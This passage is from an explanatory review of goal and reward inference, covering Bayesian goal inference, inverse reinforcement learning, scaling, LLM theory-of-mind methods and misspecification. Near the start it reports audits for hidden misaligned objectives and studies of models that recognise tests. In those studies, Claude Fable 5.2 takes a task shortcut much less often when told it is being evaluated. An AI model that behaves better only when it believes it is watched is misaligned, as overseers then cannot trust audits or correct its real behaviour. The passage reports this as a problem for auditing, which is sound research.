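The worrying objective has the smallest weight, so a reader who looked only at the top of the list would miss it. Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 20 of 34 trials (59%). Checking a fixed list of 15 objectives found one in 44% of trials, and asking a language model to describe a random sample of replies found none.

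Models trained on Obj-Disco's objectives consistently achieved more than 90% of the original reward. Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the objectives, by showing participants examples chosen to illustrate one and asking them to pick it from four options. Participants were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A list of objectives in plain English can therefore reproduce a reward well even when people struggle to recognise those objectives in examples.

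### Models that recognise a test

All these audits assume that a model behaves in the audit as it does elsewhere. That assumption is getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

One reason for concern is that models increasingly recognise tests. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In cheema's view, Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Chow (2026), in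 *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that test awareness in Chinese models also rose, from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes its findings as very tentative.

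Fitting a reward to Fable 5.2's choices, as with the traveller's routes, would give a weight against the shortcut of 0.66 without the line and 2.59 with it. More transcripts with the line would narrow the posterior around 2.59 but would not make it more accurate for ordinary use. To notice the problem, an auditor would need to compare the model's behaviour in situations that look like tests with its behaviour in situations that don't.

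## How far does each approach scale?

A method that works in a corridor can be far too slow for a city. Problems can grow by having more states, possible goals, demonstrations or people. Both approaches spend most of their computation on planning, which they use to work out how someone with a particular goal or reward would act.

### The cost of solving one MDP

Rawat and Rust give operation counts for two standard ways of solving an MDP exactly. Value iteration sweeps through the states repeatedly, and each sweep takes a number of operations proportional to |A| × |S|², for |A| actions and |S| states. The number of states is squared because an action taken in any state might lead to any of the states. Policy iteration alternates between calculating a policy's value and improving the policy, and each value calculation takes a number of operations proportional to |S|³.

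| States | One sweep of value iteration, with 4 actions | One value calculation in policy iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 400 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 million | 4 trillion | 1 million trillion |

Policy iteration usually needs only a few rounds. Value iteration can need many sweeps, because each one multiplies the remaining error by the discount factor γ. Cutting the error to 1% of its starting size takes 44 sweeps if γ is 0.9 and 459 if γ is 0.99.

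The number of states also grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe a situation. If a grid divides each continuous quantity into 10 levels, six quantities give a million states and 12 give a trillion. This is the curse of dimensionality, and Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof that no algorithm avoids it in the worst case. Real problems are often easier. For example, a road segment leads to only a handful of others, so a sweep through a road network takes far less computation than |S|² suggests.

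### Planning for each goal, or for each update

Bayesian goal inference has to plan for every goal on its list. Ramírez and Geffner's method solves two planning problems per goal, so 20 goals take 40 runs of the planner. Computing time therefore grows in proportion to the number of goals, although the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of that number. In the hall with 1,000,001 possible goals, ten steps were enough evidence at β = 1, but an observer who plans for each goal separately needs over a million plans to interpret those steps. Lists also get long quickly when goals have parts, since ten optional conditions make 1,024 combinations.

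IRL doesn't need a list of candidate goals, but it has to plan again whenever its reward estimate changes. If training takes 1,000 updates, IRL solves roughly 1,000 planning problems, while goal inference with 20 destinations solves 20 or 40. Training on trips to different destinations adds more planning problems, because each destination creates a slightly different MDP.

| Growth in | Bayesian goal inference | IRL |
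|---|---|---|
| States | Each plan takes longer | Each reward update takes longer |
| Possible goals | More plans, in proportion to the list | No list, but a more flexible reward needs more data |
| Demonstrations | Plans are reusable if the situation is the same | More planning for each new destination |
| People | Plans are reusable if people choose alike, with a prior for each person | One shared reward, or enough data to fit several |

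Both approaches have ways to reduce computation. Sequential Inverse Plan Search extends partial plans instead of solving the whole problem, and Q-based Variational IRL calculates rewards from Q-values without planning. The largest published use of IRL kept the planner but reduced the computation it required.

### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used 110 million trips recorded over two weeks to learn a reward function for choosing routes. The road network had about 200 million states, and the reward function had 360 million parameters. Training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 1.4 years. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust described it as the largest published application of IRL they knew of.

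Four techniques made this feasible:

1. **Splitting the world into regions.** Each region has its own reward model, so the models can train in parallel.
2. **Compressing the map.** The researchers merged road segments that have only one exit into the next segment, and split junctions with many exits into smaller ones. Training ran 2.7 times faster with almost no change in route quality.
3. **Starting from a better guess.** Maximum-entropy IRL normally works outwards from the destination. Starting instead from the value of the best route from each point made training 16% faster.
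4. **Planning carefully only at first.** The model treats the traveller as choosing with some randomness for the first few steps, then as following the best route to the destination, which a fast route-finding algorithm can supply.

The last technique reduces to different existing methods depending on the number of random steps. With unlimited random steps, it is maximum-entropy IRL; with one, it is Boltzmann choice with ordinary Q-values, as in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL; with none, it is a margin method. Ten steps gave the best routes and made training 70% faster than with maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also compare nearby options carefully and only approximate the rest of the journey.

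The paper reports a relative gain in route quality of 16 to 24% over an existing system that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties. Quality is the share of recommended routes that exactly match the route the traveller took. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which the researchers had no worldwide data.

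Most of the improvement came from a very detailed reward. These are the results for driving in nine metropolitan areas:

| Method | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| IRL, weighted sum of features | 45.5% |
| IRL, neural network | 46.3% |
| IRL, a separate weight for every road segment | 49.3% |
| IRL, neural network and segment weights together | 50.3% |

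Some of those segment weights correct errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large bonus for the gated segment. This helps with navigation, but someone reading the reward as a list of preferences might wrongly conclude that drivers prefer roads with gates.

The system learns one number for each parameter and doesn't measure its uncertainty, so its output doesn't show that the weight on a lane with ten recorded trips is less certain than the weight on a motorway with a million. The "Bayesian IRL" that Barnes and colleagues used for comparison was also a point estimate, the MAP version. A full Gaussian posterior would be impossible to store, because 360 million parameters have about 65 quadrillion pairwise correlations. Q-based Variational IRL does provide a posterior,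 but its largest tests used 20 demonstrations of each Atari game.

Barnes and colleagues learn one reward per region, however many people live there. The regional models did worse outside their own regions, which suggests that preferences differ from place to place. They probably differ between neighbours too. Barnes and colleagues propose personal rewards as future work, perhaps with a hierarchical model in which each person's weights start near a shared average and move away from it as that person's trips accumulate.

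### IRL as classification and regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes the search for a best policy out of maximum-entropy IRL altogether. It starts from log π(a|s), the reward that fits any behaviour, and then supplies the one missing number per state. The designer chooses a reference policy and states the average reward it earns in each state. An anchor action is the simplest case, in which the reference policy always takes an action whose reward is known. The method then has three steps:

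1. Train a classifier to predict the person's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Subtract the stated average reward, and use repeated regressions to estimate the reference policy's Q-values under the result.
3. In each state, subtract the reference policy's average Q-value from the Q-value of each action, and add the stated average reward back.

The second step is much easier than ordinary planning because the policy is fixed. The algorithm only has to work out how much reward that policy yields, and it does this once, after the classifier has finished.

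Suppose a reader who has finished the first episode of a three-part serial goes on to the second 90% of the time, and from there to the third 75% of the time. Leaving has a known reward of 0, and there is no discounting. The odds of reading the third episode are 3 to 1, so its reward is ln 3, or 1.10. The odds of reading the second are 9 to 1, which gives ln 9, or 2.20, but this includes the value of being able to read the third. Under the softmax, a state is worth more when people are less likely to leave it. Readers leave after the second episode 25% of the time, so the value of being able to continue is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The second episode's own reward is therefore 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81. The calculation uses only the observed probabilities and the known reward for leaving.

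In simulated tests with 2,500 trajectories and 40 possible actions, an earlier method called DeepPQR had a mean squared error above 4, while the new method's was below 0.5. The new method learns from every action, but DeepPQR learns part of the answer only from occasions when the person took the anchor action, and these became rare as the number of actions grew.

Rare actions can still cause errors in the first step. If an action has a probability of 0.1% and the classifier estimates 0.2%, the logarithm is off by 0.69, almost as much as the second episode's whole reward. The method also returns a point estimate, and nobody has yet shown that it works at a scale close to that of Google Maps.

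### Letting a language model suggest the hypotheses

In Bayesian goal inference, human effort is often a tighter limit than computing time, because somebody has to write down the possible goals and the rules of the environment. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) names this as a shared limitation of the earlier Bayesian methods, and describes a move towards language models as the remedy. *AutoToM* uses a language model both to suggest hypotheses and to estimate probabilities. Given a story and a question about somebody's mental state, it works as follows:

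1. Extract what an observer could see, such as actions and remarks, and arrange it on a timeline.
2. Starting from the latest moment, propose the smallest set of hidden variables that could answer the question, such as a belief or a goal.
3. Suggest a few possible values for each hidden variable, and discard the unlikely ones.
4. Ask the language model for each conditional probability, such as how likely the action is, given a belief and a goal.
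5. Multiply these probabilities and add up over the other variables to get a posterior for the answer.
6. If the answer is still too uncertain, add the hidden variable that helps most. If no variable helps enough, include an earlier moment. Then repeat from step 3.

The system decides when to stop by calculating

U = −(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

The system accepts an answer once U reaches −0.693, the score for an even split between two answers with no hidden variables. In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them while she isn't looking. The first model includes only what she saw and what she believes, and gives a probability of 0.50 that she still thinks the roses are fresh. Its U is −0.733, which is below the threshold, so the system adds her goal and her action. She is arranging the roses into a bouquet, which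 she would be unlikely to do if she thought they were ruined, so the probability rises to 0.97 and U to −0.195.

This rule rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. With three hidden variables and two possible answers, AutoToM stops once one answer reaches a probability of about 67%. Leaving out a hypothesis can also make it more confident, as happened when the observer in the corridor left out the photocopier.

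AutoToM does no planning in the usual sense. It uses a language model's estimate of how likely an action is instead of calculating a Q-value, so it can handle situations with no usable list of states. The table compares its first version with GPT-4o, the model it was built on. The household questions come from MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for things in an apartment, and each has two answer choices.

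| Questions | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks together | 63.4% | 80.9% |
| Household: what the person believes | 55.7% | 88.7% |
| Household: what the person wants | 32.3% | 62.3% |
| What A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks | 25.0% | 55.0% |

Goals were clearly harder to infer than beliefs. GPT-4o did worse than guessing on them, and AutoToM did only somewhat better. The last row shows what happens as the number of people grows. Each extra person adds another layer of beliefs to infer.

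AutoToM needed about 30 language model calls and 11,300 tokens per question. Without the step that discards unlikely hypotheses early, it used 53% more tokens for about the same accuracy. On the household questions, including every moment from the start raised the number of calls from 31 to 117 but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

*AutoToM* lists three kinds of error. The system sometimes suggests hypotheses unrelated to the question. The language model can misjudge probabilities when several hypotheses are alike. The system may also leave out a variable that matters, which makes the model too simple. The later conference version of the paper reports that the system outperforms large reasoning models and produces confidence estimates similar to people's.

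### Writing the model, or steering a larger one

A language model can also write the agent model and leave the inference to conventional software. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* does this with a system called LIRAS. The language model takes a written description and produces the rules of the environment in a standard planning language, along with the person's possible goals, beliefs and costs. It then converts each picture into a symbolic state, one grid square at a time. A Bayesian solver that extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search computes the posterior.

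The researchers also tested LIRAS without the solver, by giving the language model the finished symbolic description and asking it for the answer directly. The table shows correlations with human judgements. In the astronaut task, people watch an astronaut cross different kinds of terrain to collect packages, and infer how hard each terrain is to cross and how valuable each package is.

| Judgement | LIRAS | LIRAS without the solver | OpenAI's o3 |
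|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Gem maze with reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gem maze with two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The solver greatly improved the results of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small model inside LIRAS. LIRAS had a less consistent advantage over o3, a much stronger reasoning model. It was well ahead on the food-truck task but slightly behind on the terrain-cost and two-player maze tasks. LIRAS removes the work of writing each model by hand, but it still has to plan, and it needs a discrete world with explicitly stated rules.

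Long sequences of actions cause another problem, because small errors in judging each action accumulate. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, update the posterior one action at a time, using a language model with 405 billion parameters to estimate how likely each action is. Training a model of that size for the task would be expensive, so they trained a small one and used the change in its predictions to correct the large one:

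P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, trained(action) / P_small, untrained(action)

Suppose the large model gives a person who wants wine a 20% chance of opening the cabinet. If training raised the small model's estimate from 30% to 60%, opening it scores 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.40. All other actions together score 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.46, so the corrected chance is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.46), or 47%.

The household videos average about 36 actions each. The full system answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.0% for people. Without the correction, the same large model scored 69.4% inside the Bayesian planner. A small 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.7% after training, so task-specific training helped more than size. With text-only input, the system scored 77.8%, compared with 61.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.6% for o3-mini. But those two reasoning models had no training on the simulated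 apartments, so the gap doesn't measure the value of Bayes' rule alone.

### Do newer models still need the Bayesian machinery?

Many of these gains were measured against GPT-4o, and newer models need less help with some of the same tasks. In a false-belief test described in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), someone looks for an object that has been moved without their knowledge. Without a Bayesian method, GPT-5 consistently assigned nearly 100% probability to the place where the person would wrongly look. GPT-4o assigned it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

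Inferring goals from long sequences of actions is harder. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a symbolic method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include, such as boiling water to make tea. The language models received a formal description of a problem, a list of possible goals and some of the actions in a plan. The symbolic method works out each goal's landmarks in advance, so it doesn't have to plan again for each new observation. It picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the observed actions.

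| Method | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen | Seconds per problem, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 9.4 |

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place. This makes GPT-OSS-20B's early lead misleading, because after seeing 10% of the actions it returned 4.9 goals on average, while the landmark method returned 1.3. With all the actions, this fairly small open model almost matched the symbolic method but took about 39 times as long. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time of the test, did worst on the longest plans, where it found the right goal only 54% of the time even after seeing every action. It had to give scores before reasons, which may have lowered its accuracy, and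 later models may do better.

The landmark method doesn't use Bayes' rule, so its success is evidence that an accurate model of the problem helps. Other 2026 results support this. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) tested PDDL-MIND, which keeps an explicit symbolic record of the world's state. With GPT-4o and only three calls per question, it scored 88.3% on the household benchmark, compared with the 83.0% the paper lists for AutoToM. Without the step that checks the record for errors, it scored 77.4%. *Who Knows What* (2026) reports 95.0% on the same benchmark, also with GPT-4o, for a method that limits the evidence to what each person could know. On a second benchmark, that method correctly answered 96.7% of questions about beliefs but 84.3% of those about people's goals towards one another.

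Part of the benefit may come from keeping organised notes. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) studied how well AI agents decide what information to share, which is a different task from inferring goals. Having GPT-4o track what the other agents believed raised its score from 0.13 to 0.40. Having it keep notes of the same length and format about its own plans instead raised the score to 0.33, almost three-quarters of the improvement. Tracking beliefs helped GPT-5 too, but only by about 20%.

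These results weaken the argument that language models need Bayesian inference to answer such questions correctly. They provide less evidence about whether a model's stated probabilities are reliable, which matters more to a system that must decide whether to act or wait. None of these 2026 studies compares a current frontier model on goal inference with and without a Bayesian solver, as LIRAS did for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Where an accurate model of people's movements is available, the older method is still hard to outperform, as in the pedestrian study by Doering and colleagues.

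## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

The Bayesian planner was hard to beat on simulated pedestrians because they walked the way it assumed. Real people often don't, and a model of a person can be wrong in at least four ways:

- **Noise of the wrong size:** the person is more careless, or more careful, than β implies.
- **Systematic bias:** the person errs in the same direction each time, for example by giving too much weight to rewards that come soon.
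- **False beliefs:** the person plans sensibly but is wrong about the situation.
- **A missing goal:** the hypothesis space doesn't include what the person wants.

Researchers call this kind of mismatch misspecification. Its effects differ between the two families:

| Error | Bayesian goal inference | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of the wrong size | Too much or too little confidence | All weights too large or too small by the same factor |
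| Systematic bias | A high probability for a goal that happens to suit the biased path | Weights that mix the bias with the preference |
| False belief | A high probability for whatever is really in the place the person went | Too high or too low a value on a risky option |
| Missing goal | A high probability for the nearest goal on the list | Wrong weights on the features that remain |

### Noise of the wrong size

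Suppose the person leaving the office has a β of 0.5, but the observer assumes a β of 2. The kitchen and the exit are equally likely at first, and the Q-values of left and right differ by 2. After one step to the left, the probability of the kitchen is

- **with the assumed β:** 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 2)) = 0.98
- **with the true β:** 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × 2)) = 0.73

The observer is 98% confident when the evidence justifies only 73%. Someone with a β of 0.5 sets off in the wrong direction 27% of the time, and the observer will be confidently wrong each time.

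With equal priors, the observer still ranks the two goals correctly. But if the exit starts out nine times as likely as the kitchen, one step to the left should raise the kitchen's probability to only 0.23. The observer calculates 0.86, so it picks the kitchen when the exit is still more likely. More steps eventually correct this error, because even a careless walker steps toward the goal more often than away from it.

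In IRL, the same error does less harm. The traveller's 75% share of flat trips shows only that β times the weight on hills is 1.10, so the weight is 2.20 if β is 0.5 and 0.55 if β is 2. Every other weight changes by the same factor, so the hurried traveller would still spend up to 21 extra minutes to avoid the hill. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that, under Boltzmann choice, a wrong β leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, and that no other error in the model of choice is sure to do so.

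Bayesian goal inference lacks this protection because its rewards have a fixed size, such as −1 per step. A wrong β therefore changes the confidence in the inferred goal.

### Errors in one direction

Suppose someone can have a biscuit one step away or lunch five steps away. They value lunch ten times as much as the biscuit, but their discount factor is 0.5, so lunch is worth 10 × 0.5⁵ = 0.31 to them now and the biscuit is worth 0.5. They usually take the biscuit. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that they value lunch less than about 1.5 times as much as the biscuit.

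*Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, tested how much such errors matter, using random MDPs and a simulated car. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, it also found that a bias the observer knows about can reveal more about the reward than optimal behaviour does.

False beliefs distort the inferred rewards in a similar way. Suppose someone turns down a guaranteed reward of 6 to try for a prize they believe they have a 90% chance of winning. Their choice shows that the prize is worth more than 6 / 0.9 ≈ 6.7 to them. If the real chance is 50% and the observer assumes the person knows this, the observer will infer a value above 12.

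The photocopier problem in the corridor example comes from a missing goal. The equivalent in IRL is a missing feature. If the hilly route is also unlit and the model leaves out lighting, the inferred weight on hills will include the traveller's dislike of the dark.

### Separating wants from failings

Behaviour alone is not enough to infer people's biases along with their goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

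They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for pairs in which p(R) = π. Every possible reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because some planner ignores the reward and always returns π. For someone who walks to the kitchen, all of these fit:

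| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To reach the kitchen | Chooses good actions |
| To stay away from the kitchen | Always chooses the worst action |
| Nothing | Walks to the kitchen regardless |
| To take exactly the steps they take | Chooses whatever pays most immediately |

Watching the person in other environments doesn't help. The observer could use the roadworks to tell the traveller's dislike of hills from their dislike of delay only by assuming a planner. Without that assumption, all four explanations can match everything the person does in every environment. If a system picks one of the rewards and maximises it, the loss could be at least half as large as the worst possible one.

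When several explanations fit, people often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R gives π, so a program that produces the pair needs little extra code to produce π. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. The last two explanations in the table are close to this minimum because each needs only π and a few extra lines of code. The second explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes little more than two minus signs.

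The proof assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the simplest ones. Their reason is that a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, preferring simpler explanations can't distinguish the true reward from its opposite.

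For example, the traveller's log-odds of 1.10 could come entirely from a dislike of hills. The traveller could instead like hills, with a weight of −1.00, but have a bias of 2.10 towards the flat route because a navigation app always lists it first.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Assuming Boltzmann choice with a positive β is one example, since it rules out a person who always chooses the worst action. A Bayesian who wants to infer biases needs a prior over planners as well as one over goals, and the prior over planners is a normative assumption too.

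Another reply is to look for evidence besides behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the stronger hand. The call looks the same either way, but her reasoning differs. If Alice were a computer program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above half, an observer who could read the code would conclude that she wanted the money. For a human Alice, the observer would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents. Asking her is easier, but the observer then has to make an assumption about when people's answers match what they want.

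### Do small errors stay small?

In practice, designers assume a planner, and it is never exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the planner causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

A slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. For tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, Hong and colleagues proved that for any demonstrations and any assumed model, there could be a person who acts almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. Their proof constructs a person who strongly favours a tiny range of actions around each recorded one. The ranges are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions, but all the data fall inside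 them. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

Their positive result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

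average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × (divergence between the person's choices and the model's)

The divergence measures how much two sets of choice probabilities differ, and c reflects how sharply the choices respond to the reward. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. But the limit can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also give an upper limit on the divergence when the person is short-sighted. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, that limit is 40. Even replacing a 99% preference with a 1% preference produces a divergence of only 4.5.

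Experiments by Hong and colleagues were more encouraging. In simulations of people who were short-sighted or underestimated risk, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and inferred the position of the landing pad from their play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal flying towards a policy copied from the players. But each experiment had only one unknown number, which left little room for ambiguity.

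*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward and measure error by the difference between reward parameters. Multiplying a reward by 100 greatly changes its parameters but not what the person prefers. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when the rankings are opposite.

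Let f be the assumed model and g the person's real way of acting, each of which turns a reward into a policy. For Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy, the error is certain to stay within ε if and only if, for every reward R,

g(R) = f(R′) for some R′ within a distance ε of R

The person must act exactly as the model predicts for someone who wants nearly the same thing. A weaker condition is enough if the inferred reward only needs to have the same best policies as the true one. In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate showed that the Boltzmann model then works for anyone who, in every state, takes each action occasionally and the best actions most often. The person who usually takes the biscuit does not meet this condition. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any misspecification.

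Even a slightly wrong discount factor can cause a large error because of reward shaping. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98. Two rewards that differ by 0.98 h(s′) − h(s) then explain the behaviour equally well. If the person's real discount factor is 0.99, shaping accounts for all of that difference except 0.01 × h(s′). If h is 1,000 in the lobby and 0 elsewhere, the leftover difference is 10 for entering the lobby, and the observer can't tell which reward is right. Skalse and Abate proved that for some rewards the distance reaches at least 0.5, however small the mistake in the discount factor. They proved the same for mistakes about the transition probabilities.

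These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and restricting the rewards can rule them out. For instance, if only one transition has any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Bayesian goal inference over a list of destinations, with a reward only on arrival, is close to this case, so it is less exposed to the problem.

Skalse and Abate also proved that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward, no degree of similarity between the person's policy and the model's can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. For example, someone who takes the flat route on 50.1% of trips dislikes hills very slightly, but a tiny bias that lowers the share to 49.9% would make them seem to like hills. This is a very large error on a scale that ignores the strength of preferences, but a traveller who is almost indifferent would lose very little from it.

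### Repairing the model

One remedy is to include people's likely mistakes in the model. Alanqary and colleagues did this by adding slips and confused goals to a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. When they removed either planning mistakes or slips from the model, it did much worse on gem-maze paths that involved the kind of mistake removed. A designer therefore has to anticipate the kinds of mistake people will make. The test measured only agreement with human observers, who share the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

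Learning the model of the person from data would avoid the need to list people's mistakes. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

GRAIL, a method by Elhadad and colleagues, makes the problem easier by using demonstrations with known goals. It trains a separate policy for each goal by imitation, so the policy for the grocery includes the habit of going through the park. When a new path begins, GRAIL picks the goal whose policy best predicts the actions so far. The table compares two versions of GRAIL with a baseline that learns optimal behaviour for each goal. The scores account for both missed and mistaken identifications, and a perfect score is 1.

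| Behaviour in a small grid | Share of path seen | Baseline | GRAIL with behavioural cloning | GRAIL with GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent preference for one route, two goals | 20–40% | 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Needless turns, six goals | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Needless turns, six goals | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Optimal, six goals | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Optimal, six goals | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

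GRAIL helped most when people had a consistent habit, but the version with behavioural cloning did worse than the baseline when behaviour was optimal. Seven training demonstrations per goal were enough in this grid, although all the habits and needless turns were artificial.

The goal labels provide information that behaviour alone lacks, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Labelling requires somebody to know what the demonstrators wanted, which is feasible for destinations but much harder for preferences such as a dislike of hills. GRAIL must also choose from a fixed list of goals, so it would still miss the photocopier. Like other imitation methods, it can't predict which way the person will go when the park closes.

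Kim and colleagues do not model how people choose. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator falls short of the best by no more than the stated limit. In the corridor, suppose the observer assumes the walker wastes no more than four steps. Someone who wanted the exit would waste ten steps by walking five steps to the left, so the observer can rule out the exit without calculating any probabilities.

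They tested this on a large grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one of them. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and nearly all of them ignored any given shortcut.

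The limits are the method's normative assumption, and someone has to set them. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, while one that is too generous rules out very little. For example, a limit of ten wasted steps would not rule out the exit. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results, but they accept that better ways of setting them are needed.

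### Does keeping the posterior protect people?

A posterior can make a system more careful when the evidence is weak. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot car that meets another driver at a junction. The other driver may go straight or turn left across the robot's path. Each driver's best move depends on what the other does, so they modeled the encounter as a game and inferred the other driver's goal from how that driver moves. They ran 1,500 simulations and counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the other driver's goal.

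| What the robot plans with | Collisions when the other driver turns left and arrives first | Collisions when the other driver turns left but the robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| The full posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The most probable goal in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| The maximum-likelihood goal | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| A goal drawn from the prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Planning with only the most probable goal in the posterior, which is a point estimate, gave most of the improvement, so most of it came from combining a good prior with the observed behaviour. Keeping the full posterior helped a little more. The percentages in the first column are consistent with a total of 129 simulations, and if that was the number run, the top two rows differ by a single collision. When the other driver went straight on, the full posterior had no clear advantage, and the robot was most efficient when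 it planned with the most probable goal.

The maximum-likelihood method failed because the other driver's early movements fitted both goals about equally well, and the method committed to one anyway. The Bayesian method kept both goals in its posterior, so the robot gave way. But the simulated drivers played exactly the game that the Bayesian method assumed, and it had learned its prior from similar drivers. The results show that a posterior can help when evidence is scarce, but not what happens when the model is wrong.

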